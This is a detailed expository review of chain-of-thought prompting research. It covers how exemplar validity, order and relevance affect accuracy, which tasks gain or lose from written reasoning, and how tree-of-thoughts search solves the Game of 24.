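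The problem in the table is how many chocolates are left if Leah had 32, her sister had 42, and they ate 35. The traces are again shortened, and the scores are percentages on 800 GSM8K problems. The models are OpenAI's text-davinci-002, its successor text-davinci-003, and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on many tasks, including arithmetic with written steps.

| Exemplars | Trace for Leah's problem | davinci-002 | davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
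|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompting | None | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Valid trace | Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. They ate 35, so 74 − 35 = 39 were left. | 48.5 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | Her sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah. After eating 35, since 10 + 35 = 45, they had 45 − 6 = 39. | 39.5 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| Steps out of order | After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32 left. Leah began with 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister with 35. So in total they had 42. | 23.1 | 31.0 | 64.2 |
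| Different subject and numbers | Patricia's hair is 29 inches long. She wants 31 left after donating 19, so she needs 19 + 31 = 50 and must grow 21 more. | 11.0 | 16.2 | 64.5 |

In the invalid trace, the 6 has no basis in the problem, and the comparison between the sisters is irrelevant to the question. Even so, text-davinci-002 scored 39.5 percent with exemplars like this, and text-davinci-003 scored within three points of its result with valid exemplars.

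Wang and colleagues report that prompts with invalid reasoning keep over 80 to 90 percent of the performance. This measure is generous because the model would solve some problems without any worked reasoning in the prompt. With invalid reasoning, text-davinci-002 kept 73 percent of the gain over standard prompting. They also stress that the invalid examples led to the right answer on 62 problems where the valid ones failed, but the reverse happened on 134. Valid logic did help this model, though much less than one would expect.

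Critics objected that the tasks were few and fairly easy. In *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023) responded by testing Codex on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 varied tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average person. They wrote three invalid exemplars for each task. On average, valid exemplars gave the best results, invalid ones came "close behind", and exemplars with only answers did worst. Results varied a great deal from task to task, and the group had the resources to test only one model.

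Their invalid exemplars also contain correct guidance. One task asks for the value of a logical expression with several "not"s. The invalid trace deletes one on the grounds that English doesn't allow multiple negatives, which is an absurd reason. But the trace opens with "Let's think step by step", the phrase that raised scores without any exemplars in the tests of Kojima and colleagues, and then gives the correct rules for brackets and the order of operations. A model could ignore the bad step and still get most of the useful guidance.

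While preparing these exemplars, Schaeffer and colleagues found mistakes in the traces that earlier researchers had published for three of the tasks. In one trace, −41 becomes −61 halfway through, and −61 × −3 is then given as 123. Another mistake is only a misspelt name. The exemplars had worked well despite these mistakes, which nobody had noticed.

### Relevance and order

In experiments by Wang and colleagues, traces unrelated to their questions hurt performance. When the worked examples included such traces, such as one that answered a question about Leah with reasoning about Patricia's hair, text-davinci-002 scored 11.0 percent, worse than with no trace. The group read 20 of the traces the model wrote after seeing these examples, and 15 were about something other than the question, often cats and dogs or passengers on buses.

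New numbers also change the exemplar's final answer from 39 to 21, so this comparison mixes the effect of irrelevance with the effect of a wrong answer. Changing only the wording, which keeps the numbers and the answer, gave a score of 32.8 percent. Changing only the numbers gave 27.5 percent. Both are well below the 48.5 percent for intact exemplars, so irrelevance lowers the score by itself, but the 11.0 percent result probably overstates how much.

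Order matters too, and more for the words than for the numbers. Accuracy was 35.8 percent when only the numbers and equations in the trace were shuffled, and 25.8 percent when only the phrases around them were. After seeing jumbled phrases, the model also wrote jumbled phrases in 14 of the 20 traces the group checked.

### A cue or a lesson?

If invalid steps work nearly as well as valid ones, the exemplars can't be teaching much arithmetic. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model already had the skill from its training and that the exemplars mainly elicit it. The exemplars show the model that the answer should come after some steps, and that the steps should be in order and about the question.

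The best evidence for this is that the effect of exemplars depends heavily on the model. Flan-PaLM had already practised arithmetic with written steps, and damaging the exemplars made no difference to its score. Exemplars with text about hair, random numbers or shuffled steps all gave about 64 percent, against 21.8 for standard prompting. For this model, the exemplars only prompted it to write out steps as it had learned to do. The original GPT-3, which had no training to follow instructions, gained little from the same kind of exemplars in preliminary tests, so they could not teach it a skill it had not learned in training.

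Exemplars do more than prompt a model to think step by step. In the sports questions, the trace names the player's sport and the sport the activity belongs to, and the answer is yes if they match. When Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh put the wrong sport into the exemplars, PaLM's score fell from 93.7 to 46.0 percent, slightly below chance. PaLM would have scored higher if the exemplars had only prompted it to think step by step, so it seems to have picked up the faulty rule from them and applied it.

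A model can also learn from exemplars what the task is. In a test of sorting single digits, PaLM scored 60.6 percent with the original traces, which read 1 < 2 and so on up to 9, and 80.0 percent when the exemplars used numbers of 11 and above. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggest that the larger numbers made it clearer that the task was to sort. Similarly, Wang and colleagues got off-topic traces from text-davinci-002 because the model had learned from its exemplars that the steps needn't concern the question.

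The results with invalid exemplars indicate that on grade-school arithmetic, which was common in these models' training data, the logic of the exemplars adds little, while their layout and subject make a large difference. Wang and colleagues point out that this doesn't rule out learning from exemplars, and that a fair test needs tasks the model has had less training on. They left out the letter and coin puzzles because every step in those has the same form, so there was nothing to shuffle.

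None of these experiments included a problem with dead ends. If exemplars mostly elicit habits learned in training, then exemplars for a seating plan can elicit backtracking only in a model that already has that habit. If exemplars can also convey a rule, as the results on the sports questions suggest, they might teach some backtracking to a model that lacks it. Experiments on word problems can't settle which view is right.

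### What the model's own trace does

The steps in an exemplar can be nonsense, but experiments by Wang and colleagues suggest that the steps the model writes still matter. When text-davinci-002 saw invalid exemplars and still got the right answer, its own reasoning was sound in almost every case. They also measured how many of the correct intermediate numbers appeared in the model's traces. With invalid exemplars, the result was over 90 percent of the figure for valid ones.

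There is direct evidence that models calculate as they write. *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (2024) studied multi-step arithmetic using probes, small classifiers trained to read values from a network's internal activations. The probes could read the answers while the model was writing its trace. For each variable, the probe's accuracy rose a few tokens before the value appeared in the text.

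Brauer and colleagues saw the same thing in DeepSeek V3. When the model solved a system of equations in writing, each intermediate value appeared inside the network just before the model wrote it down. With dots in place of written steps, the values appeared in the same order as when the model answers immediately, only spread over more positions. The group warns that this is a visual comparison on a single task, but it fits the idea that dots extend one round of computation, while written steps let the model start a new round from the result of the last.

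Even a strong model can do much less without a written reasoning trace. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the task length, in human working time, at which models fail half the time when they aren't allowed to write out their reasoning. For GPT-5.5, the limit was about three minutes, and it has been doubling roughly once a year.

A trace can help a model reach its answer and still omit some of what influenced that answer. Brauer and colleagues cite experiments in which reasoning models relied on a hint in the prompt, but the share of traces that mentioned it was often below 20 percent. Such omissions matter to anyone who reads a trace to find out why a model gave its answer. They matter less for accuracy, because the model needs only its intermediate results in the trace.

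## For which tasks and models do worked examples still help?

A worked example leads the model to write out its reasoning steps, and it also shows how someone solved a similar problem. In 2022, supplying worked examples was the usual way to get models to write out these steps. Many newer models do so on their own for maths problems, so researchers can now ask separately where writing out the steps helps and whether worked examples add anything.

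### Where a written trace helps

Wei and colleagues found large gains on multi-step word problems, and small gains or losses on questions about everyday knowledge. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) checked how general that pattern is, first in published results and then in their own experiments.

The review covered all 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning and two on language processing. Of these, 110 compared chain-of-thought prompts with prompts for a direct answer, giving 1,218 comparisons. Chain-of-thought prompting added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or following a coin through a series of flips, 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average score rose only from 56.1 to 56.8 percent. The researchers don't consider this small gain a win for chain-of-thought, because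 it uses extra computation that direct answering could also use, for example by combining the answers to several prompts.

Some tasks outside mathematics, logic and symbol handling also gained a lot, but most of them still required calculation or deduction. For example, one puzzle about directions can be solved by counting steps, and a set of questions on moral scenarios requires the model to make two separate judgements and combine them in one answer.

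Published results can overstate a method's benefits, since researchers tend to report the tasks on which it works. Sprague and colleagues found the same pattern in their own experiments with 14 models on 20 datasets. Gains reached 66.9 points on GSM8K and 41.6 on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. On everyday knowledge, language understanding and reading comprehension, a reasoning trace made almost no difference. The group also checked that models gave the answer early in the reply when the prompt asked for a direct one, which keeps reasoning out of the baseline. Ariel and colleagues found that most of the published comparisons they examined lacked this check.

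The group tested 182 pairings of a model with a dataset on general knowledge, everyday knowledge and informal reasoning. The gain was statistically significant in 59 of them, and 26 of those 59 came from MMLU and MMLU Pro, two sets of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects. On these two sets, the gain came mostly from questions that involve calculation, which the group identified by checking for an equals sign in the question or the model's reply. These questions accounted for up to 95 percent of the total gain on MMLU. A user can't rely on this check to predict whether a trace will help, because the equals sign may appear only in the reply. Ten of the 14 models also gained on StrategyQA, but its makers designed it to reward breaking a question into steps.

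Sprague and colleagues split problems into a plan and its execution to find out why the gains fall where they do. In one GSM8K problem, Courtney says there were 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20 percent. A plan would be a short program that divides 48 by 1.2, and execution is the arithmetic that gives 40. Models wrote the plan and then either stated the result at once, worked through the plan in a trace, or handed it to ordinary software that runs code or checks logic. Writing a plan and answering at once did not account for most of the gain, so most of it came from execution, where a trace keeps track of intermediate results. The software did better than the trace in most cases, and the paper calls the trace "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such software.

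"To CoT or not to CoT?" defines a problem as symbolic if it fits a natural and widely accepted formal system, and a seating plan does. But finding a seating plan that works is harder than carrying one out, and the paper's experiments included very few long planning problems.

*The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning*, a survey from June 2026, still draws the same conclusion about tasks and adds that a longer trace does not necessarily contain better reasoning.

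### Tasks where a trace lowers accuracy

Psychologists have found that people do worse on some tasks when they put their thoughts into words. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, gave models six of these tasks, with and without an instruction to reason before answering. They expected the instruction to make models do worse on three of the tasks, as putting thoughts into words does for people.

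In one task, the model sees 15 made-up words that follow hidden rules for ordering letters, and must say whether a new word follows them too. In the face task, it sees a picture of a person and must find the same person among five pictures that all fit one verbal description. In the vehicle task, it learns to sort ten vehicles into two classes by going through the list up to 15 times, with feedback after each guess. The table gives scores without and with a trace.

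| Task | Measure | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Opus | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up words | Percent right | 87.5 → 64.4 | 70.7 → 62.7 | 65.9 → 67.7 |
| Faces | Percent right | 64.0 → 51.2 | 44.0 → 29.6 | 97.8 → 94.8 |
| Vehicles | Passes needed (fewer is better) | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.4 → 5.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 |

The vehicle task best shows what goes wrong. One feature predicts the class 80 percent of the time, while each vehicle has a unique colour that identifies it exactly. When GPT-4o answered directly, it got all ten right by the second or third pass, since the correct answers were already in its prompt as feedback. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it stalled at about eight out of ten, the score the 80 percent rule gives. Liu and colleagues think that reasoning in words drew the model towards the tempting general rule and away from the recorded answers.

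In the same study, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7 percent of 440 of the word problems right, against 94.0 percent for GPT-4o answering directly. These are different models, so the reasoning trace isn't the only possible cause of the gap. But GPT-4o got only 62.5 percent when it wrote a trace. Tree of thoughts, a form of external search in which a program has the model pursue several lines of reasoning, raised that to 64.6 percent.

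Liu and colleagues expected models not to share the human weakness on the other three tasks, where reasoning helped in some cases and hurt in others. One task asks whether two statements contradict each other. On one set of sentences, GPT-4o rose from 53.2 to 93.9 percent with a reasoning trace, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 73.2 to 68.2. A task about tilting glasses of water showed no significant difference. When models had to choose the best of four apartments from long descriptions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from 81 to 95 percent in the easiest cases, but Llama 3.1 70B often failed to give an answer after reasoning. The 2024 version of the paper reports no negative effects on these three tasks, but the 2025 version calls the effects mixed, which fits the numbers better. Human weaknesses are therefore a useful but rough guide to where reasoning may hurt models.

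*The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studied a different kind of task, in which the model must work out a rule from examples. A prompt might show a few lists of numbers, each paired with the list a hidden function produces from it, and ask for the function's output on a new list. The examples contain no worked steps, so the study tests only the effect of having the model write a trace. Across 16 models and nine datasets, direct answers scored 5.1 points higher on average than answers with traces, and the gap grew with the number of examples in the prompt.

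The gap relative to the scores was widest on puzzles with symbols and grids, which seems to contradict Sprague and colleagues. The results differ because the tasks make different demands. In a word problem, the model already knows how to add and multiply, and the trace helps it keep track. In these puzzles, it first has to discover the rule. Zheng and colleagues tested finding and applying rules separately, and models were better at applying a rule they were given than at finding one. On one dataset, an invented language, models that wrote traces got 16.7 percent of answers right, but they both found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5.3 percent of cases. Many right answers evidently came despite a wrong rule in the trace.

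The reasoning trace also puts text between the examples and the answer. To measure the effect of distance alone, Zheng and colleagues had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this filler got longer. Greenblatt had found that filler helps Claude Opus 4.5, but that filler was in the prompt rather than written by the model, and the task was competition maths. When Zheng's group moved the model's own reasoning before the examples, accuracy recovered substantially, though not to the level of direct answers. So distance explains part of the loss, and wrong rules probably explain much of the rest.

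Finding a rule is a small search, because the first guess may fit two examples and fail on the third. A reasoning model can drop a bad guess and try another. On three of the datasets, however, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 26.8 percent, about the same as the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 answering directly (26.5 percent) and slightly below Gemini 1.5 Pro (28.4 percent). The reasoning models in this test wrote about 40 times as many tokens as the ordinary ones. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and reasoning models have since become far better at grid puzzles of this type.

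Reasoning before answering still sometimes hurts newer models' performance. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped on questions about what a speaker really means, where the literal reading is wrong. It hurt on some trick questions, including ones about everyday physics, where the model sometimes abandoned a correct first answer. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested reasoning models on questions about what other people believe and found that longer deliberation was associated with failure. Limiting the length of the trace reduced the problem, so length itself seems to do some of the harm, beyond any tendency of hard questions to produce longer traces.

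### One sentence in place of eight exemplars

Liu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues obtained traces without showing the models any. Kojima and colleagues had done the same in 2022 with "Let's think step by step". On MultiArith, that sentence alone gave about four-fifths of the gain from eight worked examples. The share was similar on GSM8K, where the sentence raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. In the 2022 tests of invalid reasoning, the model scored 48.5 percent on 800 GSM8K problems when given eight valid examples.

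Worked examples help less with newer models. Sprague and colleagues tested 14 models with and without them and got similar results. They point out that developers now train chat models heavily on written reasoning, so the models no longer need examples to show them what reasoning steps look like.

### A marking error that made exemplars look better

Some of exemplars' remaining advantage came from the software that marks the answers. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, told models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a typeset box. Common marking programs for GSM8K took the last number in the reply instead of the boxed one. In one reply, the model boxed the correct answer, 6, but the program recorded 12. Exemplars taught models to end with the answer, so the programs missed fewer right answers. The second prompt that Kojima and colleagues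 used makes such mistakes less likely.

When Cheng and colleagues had the scoring program read the boxed number, prompts without worked examples did better than prompts with them. That comparison was not quite fair, because they corrected the scores only for prompts without examples. They then corrected all the scores and tried seven ways of choosing eight examples, from random selection to picking the problems with the most steps. For newer models, examples still gave no real gain. A few sets beat the instruction alone by about 0.2 points on GSM8K, but nearly all of them did worse than it on the harder MATH problems.

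Exemplars still helped LLaMA2-7B and Qwen-7B, two models from 2023, and the very small LLaMA3.2-1B. The answers were scored correctly this time, so the exemplars must have helped these models solve the problems. Size alone doesn't determine which models benefit, because Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without exemplars while LLaMA2-7B, with more than four times as many parameters, did better with them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models were trained on so much written reasoning that they no longer depend on examples. Their explanation fits the earlier result that damaged exemplars made no difference to Flan-PaLM.

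To see what the exemplars contributed under the faulty marking, the group replaced parts of them with "xxx". Accuracy fell when they masked the questions, and fell further when they also masked the reasoning. When they removed the closing words "So the answer is" as well, accuracy dropped to the level without exemplars. So for these models, the exemplars mainly showed how to present an answer. In another test, the group replaced half the words in the exemplars, shuffled all the words, or replaced every word. These changes usually made little difference to Qwen2.5 models, and the largest, with 72 billion parameters, sometimes did slightly better with half the words replaced.

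Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars. They also found that the models gave the exemplars low attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. But their list of errors doesn't fit this conclusion well. LLaMA3.1-8B got 183 GSM8K problems wrong without exemplars and 182 wrong with eight, and only 91 of these were the same problems. Adding exemplars therefore corrected 92 answers and made 91 others wrong, changing the result on about one in seven of the 1,319 problems. Random sampling can't explain the difference, because the model always took the most probable token. The model was clearly using the exemplars in some way, even though they barely changed its score.

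The 2022 exemplars may have been too easy for newer models, so the group also tried solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger ordinary model. R1's solution to a problem about a jigsaw puzzle includes the line "Wait, let me make sure I read that correctly." These exemplars generally worked better than the old ones, and a few sets beat the instruction alone. But the Qwen2.5 models did not start reflecting on their own work. That counts against the idea that a few exemplars can lead an ordinary model to backtrack, though a model has little reason to backtrack on problems it can usually solve in one pass.

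### Exemplars for reasoning models

Reasoning models already write long traces, and their developers were wary of exemplars. DeepSeek was concerned that the usual exemplars might lower its models' scores, and ran its evaluations without them. OpenAI's guide to its reasoning models advised against chain-of-thought prompts. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) report both points in *From Harm to Help*, where they asked whether better exemplars would remove the problem.

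The group took its exemplars from a collection of 114,000 solved problems with R1's traces. For each test question, a program picked the problems with the most similar wording. The group tested three small Qwen3 models and two models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's traces, the larger of which has 32 billion parameters.

On AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems, one exemplar lowered accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 percent, and three lowered it by up to 35 percent. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, one exemplar lowered accuracy by 1 to 5 percent, and three lowered it by 4 to 8 percent. Every model lost accuracy on both sets, including the two trained on R1's traces, even though the exemplars exactly matched the style of their training data.

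Wang and colleagues give two explanations. One is surface copying, where the model treats the new question as if it were the exemplar's. In their example, both problems use the digits 1 to 8. The exemplar's task is to form two four-digit numbers that are as close as possible, and its trace splits the digits into two groups that each add up to about 18. The new problem is about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. The model copied the split and wrote that the digits in odd positions add up to 18, as do those in even positions.

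The model's claim is true if each digit appears once, so this example is weaker than it looks. The digits add up to 36, so the two sums differ by an even number. For the number to be divisible by 11, that difference must be a multiple of 11, and it can't be more than 16, so it must be zero. The model missed the reason for the claim and the further condition that the last digit be even.

The other explanation is that the model fails to transfer the strategy. In one test problem, chairs are chosen from a row of 16 so that no chosen chair has both its neighbours chosen. The exemplar turned a similar rule into an explicit list of forbidden pairs, and the same method would work here with triplets. Instead, the model concluded that no two chosen chairs could be adjacent, a stricter rule that gives the wrong count.

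As a quick fix, the group let the model write its trace with the exemplar in the prompt, then removed the exemplar before the model gave its answer. This recovered some of the lost accuracy, but the model still did worse than when it was given the question alone. In their full method, Insight-to-Solve, the model first compares the exemplar's question with the new one, then reads the exemplar's trace and writes down which techniques would carry over, and finally solves the new question with only those notes. A longer version also has the model criticise and revise its draft.

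These steps use more computation than a single answer, so the group compared them with voting, which takes the most common of several answers the model gives without exemplars. With a vote of three, the model receives the question as many times as in the basic method, and a vote of 32 roughly matches the version with revision. These are the scores on AIME 2025, in percent.

| Model | Question only | Vote of 3 | Insight-to-Solve | Vote of 32 | With revision |
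|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-trained, 7 billion | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 52.0 | 51.3 |
| R1-trained, 14 billion | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 62.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.7 | 42.7 |

With the remedy, worked examples go from doing worse than the question alone to doing better. But on AIME, the remedy beats a vote among three answers by only two to four correct answers out of 150 (five runs through 30 problems). The version with revision does worse there than a vote among 32 answers on all three models, though on GPQA it does better than that vote on two of the three. So most of the gain on AIME could come from extra computation, and little from the worked examples.

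*Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* (2025) reports that exemplars improve reasoning models and reduce overthinking, the opposite of the original loss. The two results may differ because the exemplars served different purposes. Wang and colleagues filled the prompt with long traces about nearly identical questions, which encourages copying. An exemplar that gets a model to stop deliberating sooner can help even if the model borrows nothing from its solution. Exemplars have also helped reasoning models on some NP-hard tasks, so the losses on AIME don't show that exemplars hurt on every kind of problem.

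### Results from 2026

In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) put up to 128 worked examples in the prompt, choosing those most or least similar to each test question. Similar examples helped on a task of sorting bank customers' messages by topic. On geometry, number theory and questions about detective stories, they did worse than dissimilar examples or an unselected set. Two geometry problems can read alike but need different methods, so the steps in a similar example may suggest the wrong method.

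The group also found that adding exemplars gave unstable results with ordinary models. Even Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, sometimes got worse. They report consistent improvement for reasoning models on mathematics, but the scores are less consistent than that. The scores are the percentage of correct answers with the exemplars in their original order.

| Model and task | 16 exemplars | 32 | 64 | 128 |
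|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, geometry | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| Qwen3-14B, number theory | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3-14B, detective stories | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| GPT-5.2, geometry | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| GPT-5.2, number theory | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| GPT-5.2, detective stories | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Qwen3-14B gained nothing on geometry until the last doubling of exemplars, when its score rose eight points. GPT-5.2, the stronger model, scored about the same on geometry throughout but improved on the stories. These scores start at 16 exemplars, so they don't show whether 16 are better than none. On geometry, Qwen3-14B also wrote 24 percent fewer reasoning tokens with 128 exemplars than with 16, which fits the claim that exemplars can curb overthinking.

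Chung and colleagues then tested whether reasoning models use the steps in the exemplars. On geometry, they kept every question and answer but replaced all the traces with a copy of the first one, so nearly every trace belonged to the wrong problem. With 16 exemplars this made almost no difference. With 128, it lowered Qwen3-8B from 67.0 to 65.8 percent and Qwen3-14B from 73.1 to 70.6. This is evidence, as the group argues, that the models absorb procedures from the exemplars, but the effect is small. With the wrong traces, Qwen3-8B kept most of its gain from increasing the exemplars from 16 to 128, and Qwen3-14B kept about half.

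Exemplars helped most when the model had written them itself. These self-written exemplars worked better than the solutions supplied with the datasets and, for weaker models, better than solutions by a stronger model, even when some of their final answers were wrong. The advantage was smaller for stronger models.

The order of the exemplars also mattered, and scores varied more between random orders as the group added exemplars. The group therefore devised an order in which the subject changes gradually from one exemplar to the next. With 16 exemplars, this raised GPT-5.2's geometry score from 76.0 to 81.2 percent, whereas going from 16 to 128 exemplars in the original order had not improved it.

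## What goes wrong when a problem has to be searched?

Most problems in the tests above let a solver work forward from the first step to the answer, but the Game of 24 does not. It is also small enough that every choice can be counted. The player must make 24 from four numbers, using each exactly once and using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

### One game, counted out

Take 4, 9, 10 and 13. A move replaces two of the numbers with the result of combining them, so a game lasts three moves. At the start there are six pairs to choose from. Each pair has six possible results, because subtraction and division can go either way round. From 4 and 9, for example, a player can make 13, 36, 5, −5, 4/9 or 9/4. That makes 36 first moves. Three numbers then remain, which allow 18 moves, and after that two numbers, which allow 6:

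$$36 \times 18 \times 6 = 3{,}888$$

Some of these sequences are the same solution in a different order. The count also depends on the rules, and *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (2025) gets 1,152 by allowing four results per pair instead of six.

Only nine of the 3,888 sequences end in 24, and all nine are versions of two solutions, (10 − 4) × (13 − 9) and 4 × (9 + 10 − 13). Of the 36 possible first moves, 7 can lead to 24: 9 + 10, and the differences between 10 and 4, 13 and 9, and 13 and 10, each subtracted in either order. The table traces one first move that cannot reach 24 and one that can.

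| First move | Numbers left | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | Nothing reaches 24; the closest result is 16.9 |
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | 10 − 4 = 6, then 4 × 6 = 24 |

The sum 4 + 9 = 13 is correct and follows the rules, but it leads to a dead end, like a seating plan that leaves only two separate seats for a couple.

### What the exemplar shows

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tree of Thoughts*, used the game to test language models. They took 1,362 games from a website that sorts them by human solving time, and used numbers 901 to 1,000, which are relatively hard. They ran GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, in May 2023. Their standard prompt had five examples, each with four numbers and a finished expression. Their chain-of-thought prompt added three equations to each example. For the game above, the equations could be 13 − 9 = 4 (left: 4, 4, 10),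 then 10 − 4 = 6 (left: 4, 6), then 4 × 6 = 24.

All three equations are correct, but they don't show how anyone found them. Whoever wrote them already knew the solution, so the exemplar doesn't show that 4 + 9 fails or explain why one would try 13 − 9. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) uses similar exemplars, and one of them shows even less about how to find a solution. Its numbers are 2, 9, 10 and 12, and it starts with 12 × 2 = 24, which reaches the target with two numbers still to use. The solution works only because 10 − 9 is 1 and multiplying by 1 changes nothing, but the exemplar gives no hint of how to look for such a step.

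GPT-4 solved 7.3 percent of the games with standard prompting and 4.0 percent with chain-of-thought prompting. Writing out the steps didn't help here, though it raised the same model's score from 51 to 86 percent on a sample of 100 GSM8K problems. Yao and colleagues also drew 100 traces for each game and took the most common answer, which solved 9.0 percent of the games. Voting works when the right answer turns up more often than any single wrong one, and here right answers were rare.

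About 60 percent of the traces could no longer reach 24 after the first equation. Yao and colleagues note that these traces had failed within the first three words, such as "4 + 9", and attribute this to the model writing from left to right. Judging by their figures, though, the later steps were no easier. If 40 percent of traces could still reach 24 after the first equation and only 4 percent did, then nine in ten of that 40 percent went wrong in the next two steps.

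### A hundred attempts at the same game

The obvious remedy for a low success rate is to try again. Answers in this game are easy to check, since a few lines of code can test whether an expression uses the right numbers and equals 24. Yao and colleagues therefore also counted a game as solved if any of 100 attempts was correct, a measure called best of k.

If every attempt had an independent 4 percent chance, at least one of 100 would succeed with a probability of

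$$1 - 0.96^{100} \approx 0.98$$

The model would then solve nearly every game. It solved 49 percent.

| Prompt | Average success per attempt, percent | Solved in 100 attempts, percent | Expected if all attempts were alike, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.3 | 33 | 99.9 |
| Chain of thought | 4.0 | 49 | 98.3 |

The successes must therefore cluster on particular games. Assuming that the averages and the best-of-100 scores come from the same attempts, chain-of-thought prompting produced about 400 correct answers in 10,000 attempts, all on 49 games, or about eight for each game it solved. Standard prompting produced about 730, all on 33 games, or about 22 each. Chain-of-thought prompting did better only in the number of games it solved at least once.

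In about half the games, then, the model failed because it kept choosing moves that lead nowhere, rather than through bad luck in a single attempt. Drawing more traces mostly repeated those choices. Each of the hundred traces also follows a single line of steps and can't use what the others found, so if the first shows that 4 + 9 leads nowhere, the second can still start with 4 + 9.

### Letting a program do the searching

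The tree of thoughts hands the search to a program. In the Game of 24 it works like this:

1. The program gives the model the numbers that are left and asks for possible next moves. For the game above these would include 4 + 9 = 13 and 13 − 9 = 4. The prompt for this contains one exemplar.
2. For each position that results, the program asks the model to rate the chance of reaching 24 as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The model tries out a few continuations in writing. It can see that 5, 5 and 14 add up to 24, or that 1, 2 and 3 are too small. The program asks three times per position and combines the ratings.
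3. The program keeps the best *b* positions, drops the others and repeats the process from the ones it kept.
4. After three rounds, it takes the best line and has the model write the final expression.

With *b* = 1, this solved 45 percent of the games, and with *b* = 5 it solved 74 percent.

The score for *b* = 1 is the more informative of the two. There the program holds one position at a time and never returns to an earlier one, so its final sequence of steps looks just like a trace. Yet it solved about eleven times as many games as a single chain-of-thought attempt, because the model proposed several moves and examined where each one led before choosing. Much of the program's advantage over a plain trace therefore comes from looking ahead, and only the further rise from 45 to 74 percent comes from keeping alternatives open. Even when it keeps five positions, the program doesn't backtrack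 in this game, since it never returns to a position that has dropped out of the best five.

Proposing good moves mattered more than rating them. GPT-3.5, an older and weaker model, solved 19 percent of the problems in the same setup with a slightly longer prompt. The score was 64 percent when GPT-4 proposed the moves and GPT-3.5 rated them, and 31 percent when the roles were reversed. *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* also concluded that larger models are better at generating steps but not at telling good ones from bad.

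### Is the comparison fair?

The headline comparison, 74 percent against 4, is between a long computation and a single short answer. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates that the search visited about 70 positions per game and called the model four times for each, or about 280 calls. The 49 percent from 100 traces is a better comparison because the two methods wrote similar amounts of text. By the paper's own count, the search wrote about 5,500 tokens per game and the 100 traces about 6,700, and the search still solved about 50 percent more games.

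Yao and colleagues report that the search cost $0.74 per game and the 100 traces cost $0.47, but also that the search used fewer prompt and output tokens than the traces. These figures can't all be right if both methods were charged the same token prices. The search probably keeps its advantage over repeated sampling either way, because to catch up, a second hundred traces would have to do much better than the clustering of the first hundred suggests.

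Another baseline solved 27 percent of games. The model wrote an expression, was told whether it was correct, and revised it up to ten times.

The program also supplied knowledge that the model would otherwise have had to find. Its designers had decided that a step is one equation, that three rounds are enough, that the model should see the remaining numbers each time, and that it should reject positions whose numbers are too big or too small. A general version of the method, without these decisions, added little on problems that need no search. On 100 questions from each benchmark, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 86 to 90 percent on GSM8K and from 82 to 83 percent on StrategyQA.

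A program that knows this much could also solve the game without a language model, by running through the 3,888 sequences. *Novelty-based Tree-of-Thought Search for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (2026) reports that a simple pruning rule can discard 88.2 percent of positions on average in the same task. The 74 percent is therefore evidence that GPT-4 could propose and judge moves well enough to solve most of these games when something else kept track of the alternatives, and that three equations in an exemplar did not get it to do this by itself. It doesn't show that a language model is a good way to play the Game of 24.

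### Crosswords, with and without going back

Yao and colleagues also tested small crosswords, where the search is deeper and the program does backtrack. Each puzzle is a five-by-five letter grid with ten clues. They tested on 20 puzzles and used five others as exemplars in the prompts. The chain-of-thought exemplars listed the words in order, across and then down.

Here the program uses depth-first search, following the most promising option as far as it will go before trying another. The model suggests words and rates its confidence in each, and the program fills in the best one. The program then asks the model whether any word fits the letters already in place for each remaining clue. If the clue is "To heap" and the grid gives "tm_s_", the model should answer that no word fits. The program then abandons this line (called pruning) and returns to the previous position to try the next word.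 It stops after 100 steps and returns the fullest grid it found.

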